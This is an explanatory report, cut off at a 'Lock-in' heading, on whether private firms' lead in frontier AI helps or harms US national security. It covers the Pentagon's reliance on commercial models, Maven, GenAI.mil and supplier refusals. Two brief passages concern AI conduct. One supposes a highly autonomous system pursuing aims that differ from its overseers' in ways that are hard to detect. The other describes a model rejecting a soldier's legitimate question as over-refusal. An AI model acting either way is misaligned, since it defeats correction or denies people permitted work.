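# Does private-sector leadership in AI strengthen or weaken national security?

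## What does it mean for private firms to lead in AI, and what counts as national security?

Private firms lead in artificial intelligence (AI) when they, rather than states, build the most capable systems and decide when and to whom to release them. This is the case in the United States today, where a few American firms build the most advanced systems and the armed forces and intelligence agencies rent access to them, as banks and hospitals do. The opposite is a state-directed model, in which the government sets the aims of AI development and can compel firms, private or state-owned, to serve them. China is the main example, although companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build its leading models. Analysts disagree about which arrangement leaves a country safer, partly because they disagree about what "safer" should mean.

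The systems in question are frontier models. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) define frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A single general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as writing software, summarising reports and looking for flaws in a computer network. A model drops off the frontier when better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could do before. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore use another term, "powerful AI", for systems capable enough to matter to national security, whether or not they are at the frontier.

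Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026. If a company holds back a dangerous model, an open-weight model with similar capabilities will therefore probably appear within months rather than years. However, the estimate is an average over general capability, and the lag in any one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

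### The AI stack and who holds it

The layers of technology behind an AI service are known as the AI stack. Gertz and Kilcrease identify three layers: infrastructure (chips, data centres and the cloud services that rent them out), foundation models, and the applications people use.

Infrastructure is the most concentrated. Chips from the American designer Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon account for much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. It makes them mainly in Taiwan, although an American expansion began operating in 2025. Ownership of computing capacity has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and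 Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

At the model layer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, with Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Alibaba and DeepSeek in contention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing capacity of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic that of about 1.2 million. Both companies rent nearly all of this capacity from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor. An agency that uses Anthropic's models therefore also depends on the companies that supply its hardware, some of which compete with Anthropic.

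The application layer is more crowded. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding tools, and specialised products for lawyers or engineers. Gertz and Kilcrease think China is arguably more competitive here than in models. Some firms work at every layer. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own search and email.

Governments build few notable AI models, and the public share of AI computing power has shrunk. In 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI's report lists as notable, and universities working alone produced one. Epoch AI's curators choose which models count as notable, so the list is not a census, but industry's lead is too large for that to matter much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputing performance in its dataset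 in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus. The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing systems, and companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the shift to private ownership may well be larger than these figures show.

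Private firms have led in computing power for only a few years, and they took the lead by outspending governments. Summit, one of the US government machines that dominated the field in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Firms fund machines on that scale through commercial sales. Better computers yield more capable models, which attract users and then further investment, while public supercomputing budgets have grown slowly.

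Firms have also become more secretive as they have pulled ahead. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data volume of several of their largest models. A government buyer has little means of checking how a model came to behave as it does unless its contract requires the firm to disclose more.

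### How AI departs from the nuclear precedent

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Gertz and Kilcrease use nuclear energy as a comparison. European academics supplied the first ideas, and the US government then built the atomic bomb through the wartime Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 later opened the way to private nuclear power plants.

Between those dates the state had almost total control. The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), except research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned the material, even when private researchers lawfully made it with their own money. They received compensation and could keep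 the material only with permission. Private firms still did some of the work, because the Commission could hire contractors to run production. These contractors worked in government-owned plants, submitted to frequent inspection and needed authorisation to subcontract.

The 1954 act loosened these terms gradually. It let companies own nuclear facilities and use fissionable material, but the Commission kept ownership of the material until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

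In AI, private firms own the facilities and the products, and the government is a customer. Firms reached this position early, while developers are still learning what the technology can do and what risks it carries. When Congress opened nuclear technology to private firms in 1954, the government had already run it for more than a decade and knew it firsthand. With AI the order is reversed, and legislators must learn about frontier models largely from the companies they might regulate.

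The comparison has limits. Congress could monopolise nuclear technology because a bomb requires scarce physical material, which officials can weigh and lock away. By contrast, anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they are already privately owned around the world.

State control did not guarantee good oversight either. The 1954 act told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the agency's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting too weak, according to *Our History*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1974 Congress decided to abolish the agency and give its regulatory work to a separate body, the NRC.

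### From wartime planning to rented technology

American dependence on private suppliers predates AI. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes a shift over several decades. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons, including prices, wages and the allocation of scarce materials. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing technology development to contractors, and it did so faster over the next two decades, giving up much of its own capacity to build weapons, maintain systems and manage what it bought. Officials expected commercial competition to deliver innovation sooner and at lower cost. After the Cold War, defence budgets fell and the industry merged into a handful of dominant firms. According to Toh and Mullins, costs did not fall and the military ran short of equipment.

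Toh and Mullins regard AI as the latest case of the same policy and potentially the most consequential. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to inspect or change the models and data systems that inform its operations. Even the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven with taxpayers' money, belongs to the data company Palantir. Such arrangements risk lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is costly or slow to replace. Toh and Mullins argue for rebuilding public capacity, and their history is selective in support of that argument, but they do not want the military to stop buying commercial technology. They accept that buying it well saves money and frees public resources for core defence work.

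A maker of fighter aircraft has few possible customers besides its own government and that government's allies. AI firms, by contrast, sell mainly to businesses and consumers, and industry insiders generally expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue, Gertz and Kilcrease report. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users. The Pentagon is a prestigious customer, but an AI company can survive without it, so the Pentagon has less leverage than a dominant buyer normally would.

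### Three security interests, and how they collide

"National security" in this debate covers more than military strength. Gertz and Kilcrease divide the American interest in powerful AI into three parts.

One national security goal is to gain the benefits of AI while limiting misuse, the deliberate use of AI for harm. Capable models can make it easier to mount cyberattacks, develop biological or chemical weapons, spread disinformation or support an enemy's military operations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and it gave access only to approved users who would strengthen their cyber defences. No official had to approve that decision. Such safeguards are at each firm's discretion, and determined users can often get around them.

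The interest in keeping AI systems reliable and controllable is about preventing harm that nobody intends. In mild cases, a model misreads an instruction or behaves unpredictably in a new situation. In severe cases, a highly autonomous system pursues aims that differ from those of its developers and users, in ways that are hard to detect or correct. Developers train models to do what people want, but it is still hard to explain why a model acted as it did.

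The remaining interest, a geopolitical one, is to keep an advantage over rivals, above all China, in building AI and spreading it abroad. The advantage matters because AI has military uses, and because a country whose companies supply the world's AI can threaten to cut its customers off.

These interests can conflict. A government intent on staying ahead of China may let developers neglect the risks of misuse and loss of control, but if it pauses development until those risks are solved, rivals that don't pause may overtake it. Wide adoption spreads the benefits of AI but also gives capable tools to more people who would abuse them. Selling chips abroad helps other countries build AI industries that could one day challenge the American lead. If the United States refuses to sell, however, those countries may buy from Huawei instead, and Washington would lose the chance to attach safety conditions.

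Gertz and Kilcrease conclude that the United States should advance all three interests together and sacrifice none. That aim is reasonable, but it gives officials no rule for choosing between the interests when they conflict. The list also reflects American priorities. The French or South Korean government may want safe and controllable AI as much as the US government does, but not want to depend on American suppliers for it.

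### Resilience and the three tests

All three interests concern preventing harm or keeping a lead, not how well a society copes when prevention fails. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from accidents, attacks and disruption. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) divides it into the short-term ability to absorb a shock and recover, the longer-term ability to plan for and adjust to the next one, and the ability to make deeper changes to institutions. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a hospital network, for example, backups and staff who can work on paper provide the short-term capacity. Improving defences before the next attack is adjustment, and changing how hospital security is organised and funded is deeper change.

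*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) instead defines a resilient society as one that can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. This definition suits AI better in one way, since a defence built against this year's models may not work against next year's. "Resilience" is easy to apply too broadly, though, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that it could become an empty buzzword. The term is useful only when it refers to something a society can or cannot do.

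Taken together, the three interests and the idea of resilience yield three tests of whether private leadership serves a country's security:

- Access: can the state use the best AI?
- Control: can the state rely on that AI and govern its use?
- Resilience: can society absorb the harm AI does?

A country can pass one of these tests and fail another. A ministry that rents the best model has access to it, but its control is weak if the supplier can withdraw the service or if the supplier's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model, forbids the ministry's task. Running an older open-weight model on its own machines would give the ministry more control but somewhat less capability. Neither choice helps a hospital whose systems an attacker has encrypted.

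Control also has to apply to the state. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that governments hold a monopoly on the use of force, and that powerful AI in military, police and surveillance work could let them intrude on citizens' privacy more pervasively than ever, with serious consequences for democratic institutions. Privacy and democratic integrity therefore limit what a government may do in the name of security, even where a measure would work. They are also part of what security policy exists to protect, alongside territory and lives. A government that used AI to watch its critics or manipulate an election would be damaging the country's security even if no foreign enemy gained by it.

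## How could private leadership make a country safer?

The strongest argument for private leadership is that a state can buy better AI from private firms than it could build itself, and get it sooner. Its defenders say firms build better AI faster because they have more money to spend, rivals to beat, commercial customers who share the cost, and a wider pool of people to hire from.

A lead in AI also gives defenders time. *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the final report of a commission set up by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that while American firms stay ahead, the government and the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their cyber defences before hostile states have equally capable tools. The commissioners include executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, all of which stand to gain from policies that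 protect the American lead. The head start is short, since open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, but even a few months matter to a company that has to repair software flaws before an attacker's AI finds them.

### Private money and public budgets

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company guidance collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. The total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Most of the growth comes from data centres and the chips inside them.

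Public AI budgets are far smaller. Federal funding for AI research and development has stayed at around $3.3 billion a year for four years, the Atlantic Council commission finds. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. That figure includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication. A year earlier, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

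These figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' capital spending also covers ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, while the $3.3 billion pays for research. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain.

The United States may be able to afford to match its companies. The Pentagon's whole request for 2027 is $1.45 trillion, about twice what the four firms plan to spend. But most of that money is for pay, ships, aircraft and munitions, so Congress would have to take money from those or find more, while companies need only persuade their investors.

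Congress may not provide the AI money that the Pentagon has requested. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $350 billion of the request, including $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, outside the annual spending bills. The administration hoped to pass this part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. According to Defence Blog, a military news site, a new $4.2 billion line for the military's own AI infrastructure depends entirely on reconciliation. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that nearly all of a separate $54.6 billion request for drones and other autonomous systems does too. Leading Republican appropriators have since cast doubt on the plan, and the Senate's defence bill moves only about $69 billion of the $350 billion into regular funding, according to the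 Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that governments had to pay for the atomic bomb and the moon landing because nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use. Private investors paid for AI because it had paying customers early and ran on cloud computing, which companies already knew how to build. Taxpayers therefore got a strategic technology without financing most of it. Both writers worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic.

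Private funding also has a weakness because investors expect a return, and Chang reports that they are watching closely for one. If revenues disappoint, the companies will cut back regardless of the security situation, and a government with no programme of its own would have nothing ready to replace them.

### Competition and shared costs

Several firms working separately can try several approaches at once, and each has to respond when a rival releases something better. A single state programme can stay committed to a poor design for years. While the Atlantic Council commission sat, from October 2025 to June 2026, leading AI developers released about eighteen frontier models, roughly one every two weeks.

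That pace is remarkable, but rivalry may not have caused it, because spending on computing rose steeply over the same period. Rivalry also does not require private leadership, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and others compete fiercely inside China's state-directed system. The commission reports that Chinese open-weight models went from 1.2% of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. That growth is striking, but the commission goes too far in treating it as a share of global AI use, since OpenRouter is one service and caters mainly to developers.

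Competition also benefits a government buyer more directly, by letting it switch suppliers if one fails or raises its prices. A country with a single state laboratory would not have that option. The Pentagon now offers three companies' models on GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. An official said the department wants to avoid depending on any one vendor, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

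Private leadership can also spread the cost of developing AI across many customers. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so when businesses and consumers cover most of that cost, the military pays only a small part, plus the cost of running and securing its own version. By contrast, taxpayers bear nearly all the development cost of a fighter aircraft, which has few other buyers. Gertz and Kilcrease add that business customers tend to be more cautious about risk than consumers, so some of the reliability that an intelligence agency needs may come from features that banks and insurers already demand.

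However, the products the military gets this way are mostly designed for offices. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified work that involves many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Firms have less reason to spend scarce engineering time on tools that only the military would use.

### Talent

AI companies can offer researchers high pay and, probably as important, enough computing power to test their ideas. The Atlantic Council commission cites a Stanford report that found academics with any access to AI chips typically have one to eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

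Companies can also hire foreigners more easily than governments can. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of AI research between 2010 and 2021, which found that 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States came from abroad. American security clearances generally require citizenship, so a classified state programme would have had to do without many of these people or wait years for them to naturalise.

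The government has struggled to keep the specialists it recruits. According to Buchanan and Collins, the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, and many of them have since left or lost their jobs. The concentration of talent in private companies is one of the strengths of private leadership, but it also puts the state at a disadvantage. An official who has to judge whether a model is safe to use in a military operation needs much the same expertise as the people who built it, and most people with that expertise work for the supplier.

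### National champions

Company leaders have made the broadest claims for private leadership. In a July 2024 opinion piece in the *Washington Post*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted "democratic AI" with "authoritarian AI" and wrote that "there is no third option". He credited the American lead to a political system that gave companies, entrepreneurs and academics the freedom to build (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*). He warned that if authoritarian states took the lead, they could use AI to entrench their power, force companies to hand over user data and develop new cyberweapons.

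Altman then asked Washington for stronger security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. His *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* (2024) describes partnerships with government as a way to "equip U.S. firms with the computing power" they need, and OpenAI would be one of those firms. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also found an implied message that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

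In a statement on AI and national security, Google calls private-sector leadership in chips and infrastructure "absolutely critical". It wants trade and export policies that help American companies outcompete China and its "national champions", companies that a government favours so they can win markets abroad. It also wants agencies to buy AI and cloud services faster. Google supplies chips and cloud services, including to the government, so it would profit from all of these measures.

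A serious argument for national champions is that a company that supplies data centres and AI services around the world earns money to develop the next generation, and its foreign customers come to depend on American technology instead of Chinese. On this view, a rule that holds back an American company helps Huawei or Alibaba, even if the rule makes sense at home.

Taken that far, though, the argument would count against almost any regulation, including rules that prevent accidents. It also assumes that what helps the companies helps the country keep its lead, and the chip trade suggests otherwise. Buchanan and Collins describe how the second Trump administration, after heavy lobbying by industry, began to dismantle controls on selling advanced chips to China. In July 2025 it reversed an April decision to cut China off from newer chips. China is a large market for chip designers, but it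 is also the Pentagon's main rival, and Buchanan and Collins expect the sales to speed up Chinese AI development.

Gertz and Kilcrease warn that the government may lose some of its power to protect its security interests if one supplier becomes too big to fail. Advocates of publicly owned AI, including Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, reject the case for national champions altogether.

### From a national lead to state access

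A country's companies can lead the world in AI while its soldiers and analysts work with older AI tools or none. The public can use a new model on the day of its release, but a defence official can't use it on the job until the supplier runs it in a computing environment that meets the department's security rules, officials authorise it, and someone finds the money. Classified work takes place on separate networks with stricter requirements.

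GenAI.mil illustrates the delay. When the Pentagon announced the portal in December 2025, Google's Gemini was available first, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude would follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026, while a dispute over contract terms kept Claude out. Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information and nothing above that level.

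*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, November 2025) says there was "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many of the most important defence needs. It attributes this to a shortage of suitable computing infrastructure and to slow policy and procurement. All three authors are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and their proposals would give the national laboratories a larger role, so they have an institutional interest in the diagnosis. However, the Senate Appropriations Committee has a similar complaint about new technology in general. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists slow procurement among the weaknesses that American military operations exposed in 2026.

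Access has improved since the Los Alamos paper. By July 2026, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), out of the more than 3 million people it is meant to serve. That is fast for any large organisation, although the number of users doesn't show how much they rely on the tools. The Atlantic Council commission's chairs also mention confirmed uses of AI in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran, so the armed forces are not using it only for office work.

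A lack of money can delay the adoption of AI even when the technology is ready. In June 2026 the president ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the armed forces buy most command software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained those accounts. An $87.6 billion emergency request that month included no money specifically for AI software. The budget problem is real, though Lackey acknowledges a commercial interest in fixing it as an employee of Onebrief, which sells such software to the military.

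Buchanan and Collins compare AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War. Germany was the first to master its use, which helped it defeat both countries' armies in France in 1940. American AI companies could likewise invent the best systems while another country's army makes the best use of them.

### How much of the lead comes from private ownership?

European AI companies are also private, but none leads the field, so private ownership cannot fully explain the American lead. Government actions are among the other causes.

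Public money paid for much of the early science. According to the Atlantic Council commission, deep learning and reinforcement learning, the techniques behind today's models, came out of federally funded university laboratories. Publicly funded Canadian universities also deserve a share of the credit. The commission warns that over-reliance on the private sector will narrow the range of new approaches, because companies have little reason to fund research without a commercial use. The warning carries some weight because the commission includes so many technology executives, although their companies would also benefit from more public research.

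The federal government has done little to keep up this support. An official task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives academics and small businesses access to computing power and data. That is over $430 million a year, but the programme receives about $30 million.

Private companies have made good use of the many researchers and founders who came from abroad, but the state decided whether to admit them through its immigration policy. The commission notes that 60% of the American start-ups on *Forbes* magazine's 2025 list of leading AI companies had founders from abroad.

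American capital markets are a better argument for the private model, because they let companies raise more money than European companies can. But these markets also depend on stable laws and a large domestic economy, so a country cannot reproduce them just by leaving AI to private firms.

Part of the lead also comes from China's difficulties. Buchanan and Collins call its inability to make large quantities of advanced chips a "devastating disadvantage" that American export controls have made worse. The government imposed those controls, and chip companies lobbied against them.

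No one has worked out how much each cause contributed, and they are hard to separate because each depends on the others. Private ownership is probably the best explanation for the scale of spending, and so for the speed of recent progress, but it explains much less about where the ideas and people came from.

### The limits of the hands-off approach

Buchanan and Collins credit light-touch policy with America's lead in AI, but they argue that this approach is reaching its limits. They write that further progress depends on electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, which companies cannot secure without the government's help.

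Electricity is the most concrete of these problems. Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI. The United States added almost no net new power between 2005 and 2020. China now produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months it has installed over 90 gigawatts of new clean capacity. The capacity figure somewhat overstates China's advantage, because solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their rated capacity on average.

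AI companies that cannot get enough electricity in the United States may build data centres abroad, perhaps in the Gulf. Buchanan and Collins see a security risk in this, because a foreign government that fell out with Washington could shut down data centres that the American economy and armed forces had come to rely on. Private investment would then have improved American AI but reduced the country's control over it.

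The US government benefits from foreign AI researchers but has begun to discourage them. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. Large AI companies can pay that for a star researcher, but universities and young companies, where many foreign specialists begin their American careers, often cannot.

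Espionage threatens America's lead in AI. A Chinese company that obtained a trained model's parameters would avoid the cost of training, and stolen algorithmic techniques would help it get more from its limited supply of chips. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on charges of passing the company's chip designs to China. Buchanan and Collins think AI companies probably guard their secrets much less well than the government guarded those of the atomic and space programmes, because the government has had so little to do with AI development. If so, some of China's progress may come from work that American investors funded.

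They propose that the government help companies obtain electricity, recruit abroad and defend themselves against foreign intelligence services, and that companies in return help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. They would prefer an arrangement similar to the American railways of the nineteenth century, which private companies planned and built while the government organised permits and set safety standards. Neither writer wants the kind of state control applied to nuclear technology.

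The railways are a less reassuring precedent than Buchanan and Collins suggest. Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers on trains until 1893, more than sixty years after the first American railways opened, and by then thousands of workers had died or lost hands and fingers coupling cars.

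## How do security agencies depend on commercial AI, and where can that fail?

A commercial AI model on a secret military network depends on its developer, a cloud company's computers, and other software that supplies it with intelligence and passes its answers to soldiers and analysts. The US government owns some of this hardware and software and rents the rest, often from several companies. If any of it fails, users may lose access to the model.

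### Project Maven

The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against the military work. Palantir took over soon afterwards and is still the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

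The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, which shows intelligence from many sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in drone video or satellite pictures with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. The software then suggests aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target and compares them by distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

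In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Stanley, 13,000 in 38 days. These figures measure speed and volume, but they don't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

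*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. It requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the defence budget and makes it harder to abandon.

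### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Security agencies depend first on commercial computers. The Pentagon buys most of its cloud services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion. It originally planned to give a single company up to $10 billion over ten years, as Nextgov's *DOD’s Long and Winding Road to (Hopefully) Deploying an Enterprise Cloud* (2022) recounts, but in December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The government owns the data it puts in these clouds but rents the machines and much of the software that runs them.

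A classified cloud needs its own secure facilities, so the Pentagon cannot meet rising demand by renting more ordinary capacity. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The "AI arsenal" in the 2027 budget request would pay for data centres that the government owns and contractors operate. Until Congress funds them, a shortage of secure computing power can prevent users from getting a working model that the supplier is willing to provide.

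Security officials then have to authorise the system. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level", with Level 5 covering sensitive unclassified information and Level 6 covering secret information. The state fully controls this decision but can take a long time to make it. In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (2026), Green, an Army acquisition officer, puts the usual wait for new software at 6 to 18 months. ChatGPT arrived on the Pentagon's portal almost seven months after OpenAI announced the move in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026).

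Authorisation mainly shows that a system protects the data inside it. Finding out whether the model gives good answers in a crisis takes separate testing under realistic conditions. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University that is critical of the Pentagon's AI buying, reports that the department has sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk to civilians. An AI system could therefore be judged secure enough to deploy before anyone knows how often it is wrong.

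Security agencies use AI models that their suppliers own. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business that began in November 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes for national security, though it committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Through these agreements, the Pentagon bought access to the companies' models and help from their engineers.

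The Pentagon had four agreements but fewer working suppliers. CSIS describes Anthropic's Claude as the model behind Maven's language features, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Michael added that he could not just turn on another model, because connecting one to classified systems took a lot of work. The position has since improved. Court filings in June 2026 disclosed that the military had also used a version of xAI's Grok in Maven against Iran, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

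A language model in Maven has only the battlefield information that other software passes to it. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects the model to that information. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded or objects that computer vision has found, and they can build assistants for particular jobs. If the platform fails or passes on outdated data, even the best model available will not fix the problem.

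Accounts differ on who owns Maven. Toh and Mullins say Palantir does. In *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent (2026) quotes an October 2026 Marine Corps message that calls Maven "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software containing Pentagon-owned data and interfaces.

Both descriptions are probably right about different parts of Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, helped develop Maven and has produced computer-vision models for it. But the Marine Corps (2025) announced that it had bought an enterprise licence, which it would not need for software that the government owned outright. The announcement lists two Palantir products, Foundry and Gaia, among the tools. If the licence ended, the Pentagon would keep its data but could lose the software that makes it usable.

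The last step is the user. The government employs the analysts and officers, decides who gets an account, and is responsible for what they do with the answers. It can still become dependent at this step, because people who use an AI system every day get less practice working without it.

GenAI.mil, the portal for everyday office work, shows how quickly such habits can form. Roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, many of them on models that military laboratories had built. By September 2026, about 500,000 of the portal's 1.7 million users were using AI almost every day, according to Mazol (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher total from the same month. The two totals conflict, and Mazol's may have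 been out of date. Either way, most of the department has tried commercial AI within a year, and Mazol plans to extend frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks.

### When a supplier refuses

Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 did limited damage because the project was a year old and another company wanted the work. A refusal is much more serious once soldiers rely on the service, as Ukraine discovered with Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

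Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink for communications and drone operations soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In a 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted that version, so both men now reject the popular story that Musk cut off coverage near Crimea during an attack.

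Another incident remains in dispute. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and that troops lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The undisputed facts alone are enough to worry a defence ministry, because a company's owner decided whether an ally could use a communications service in a military operation. The Pentagon did not sign its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine until 2023.

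An AI company can refuse a security agency in several ways. It can decline to renew a contract, as Google did, or forbid certain uses in its usage policy, the issue in Anthropic's 2026 break with the Pentagon. It can also train the model to reject some requests. A soldier might discover that kind of refusal only in the middle of a task, for example when the model rejects a legitimate question about explosives because it resembles one a terrorist would ask.

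Wei and Shu (2026) point out in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that once a customer has built its work around one model, the supplier gains bargaining power just by being able to withdraw it. That power is limited because a company that abandoned soldiers in wartime would probably lose other government business, and because the state has legal powers that ordinary customers lack. But neither would immediately restore the service if it stopped.

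### Lock-in

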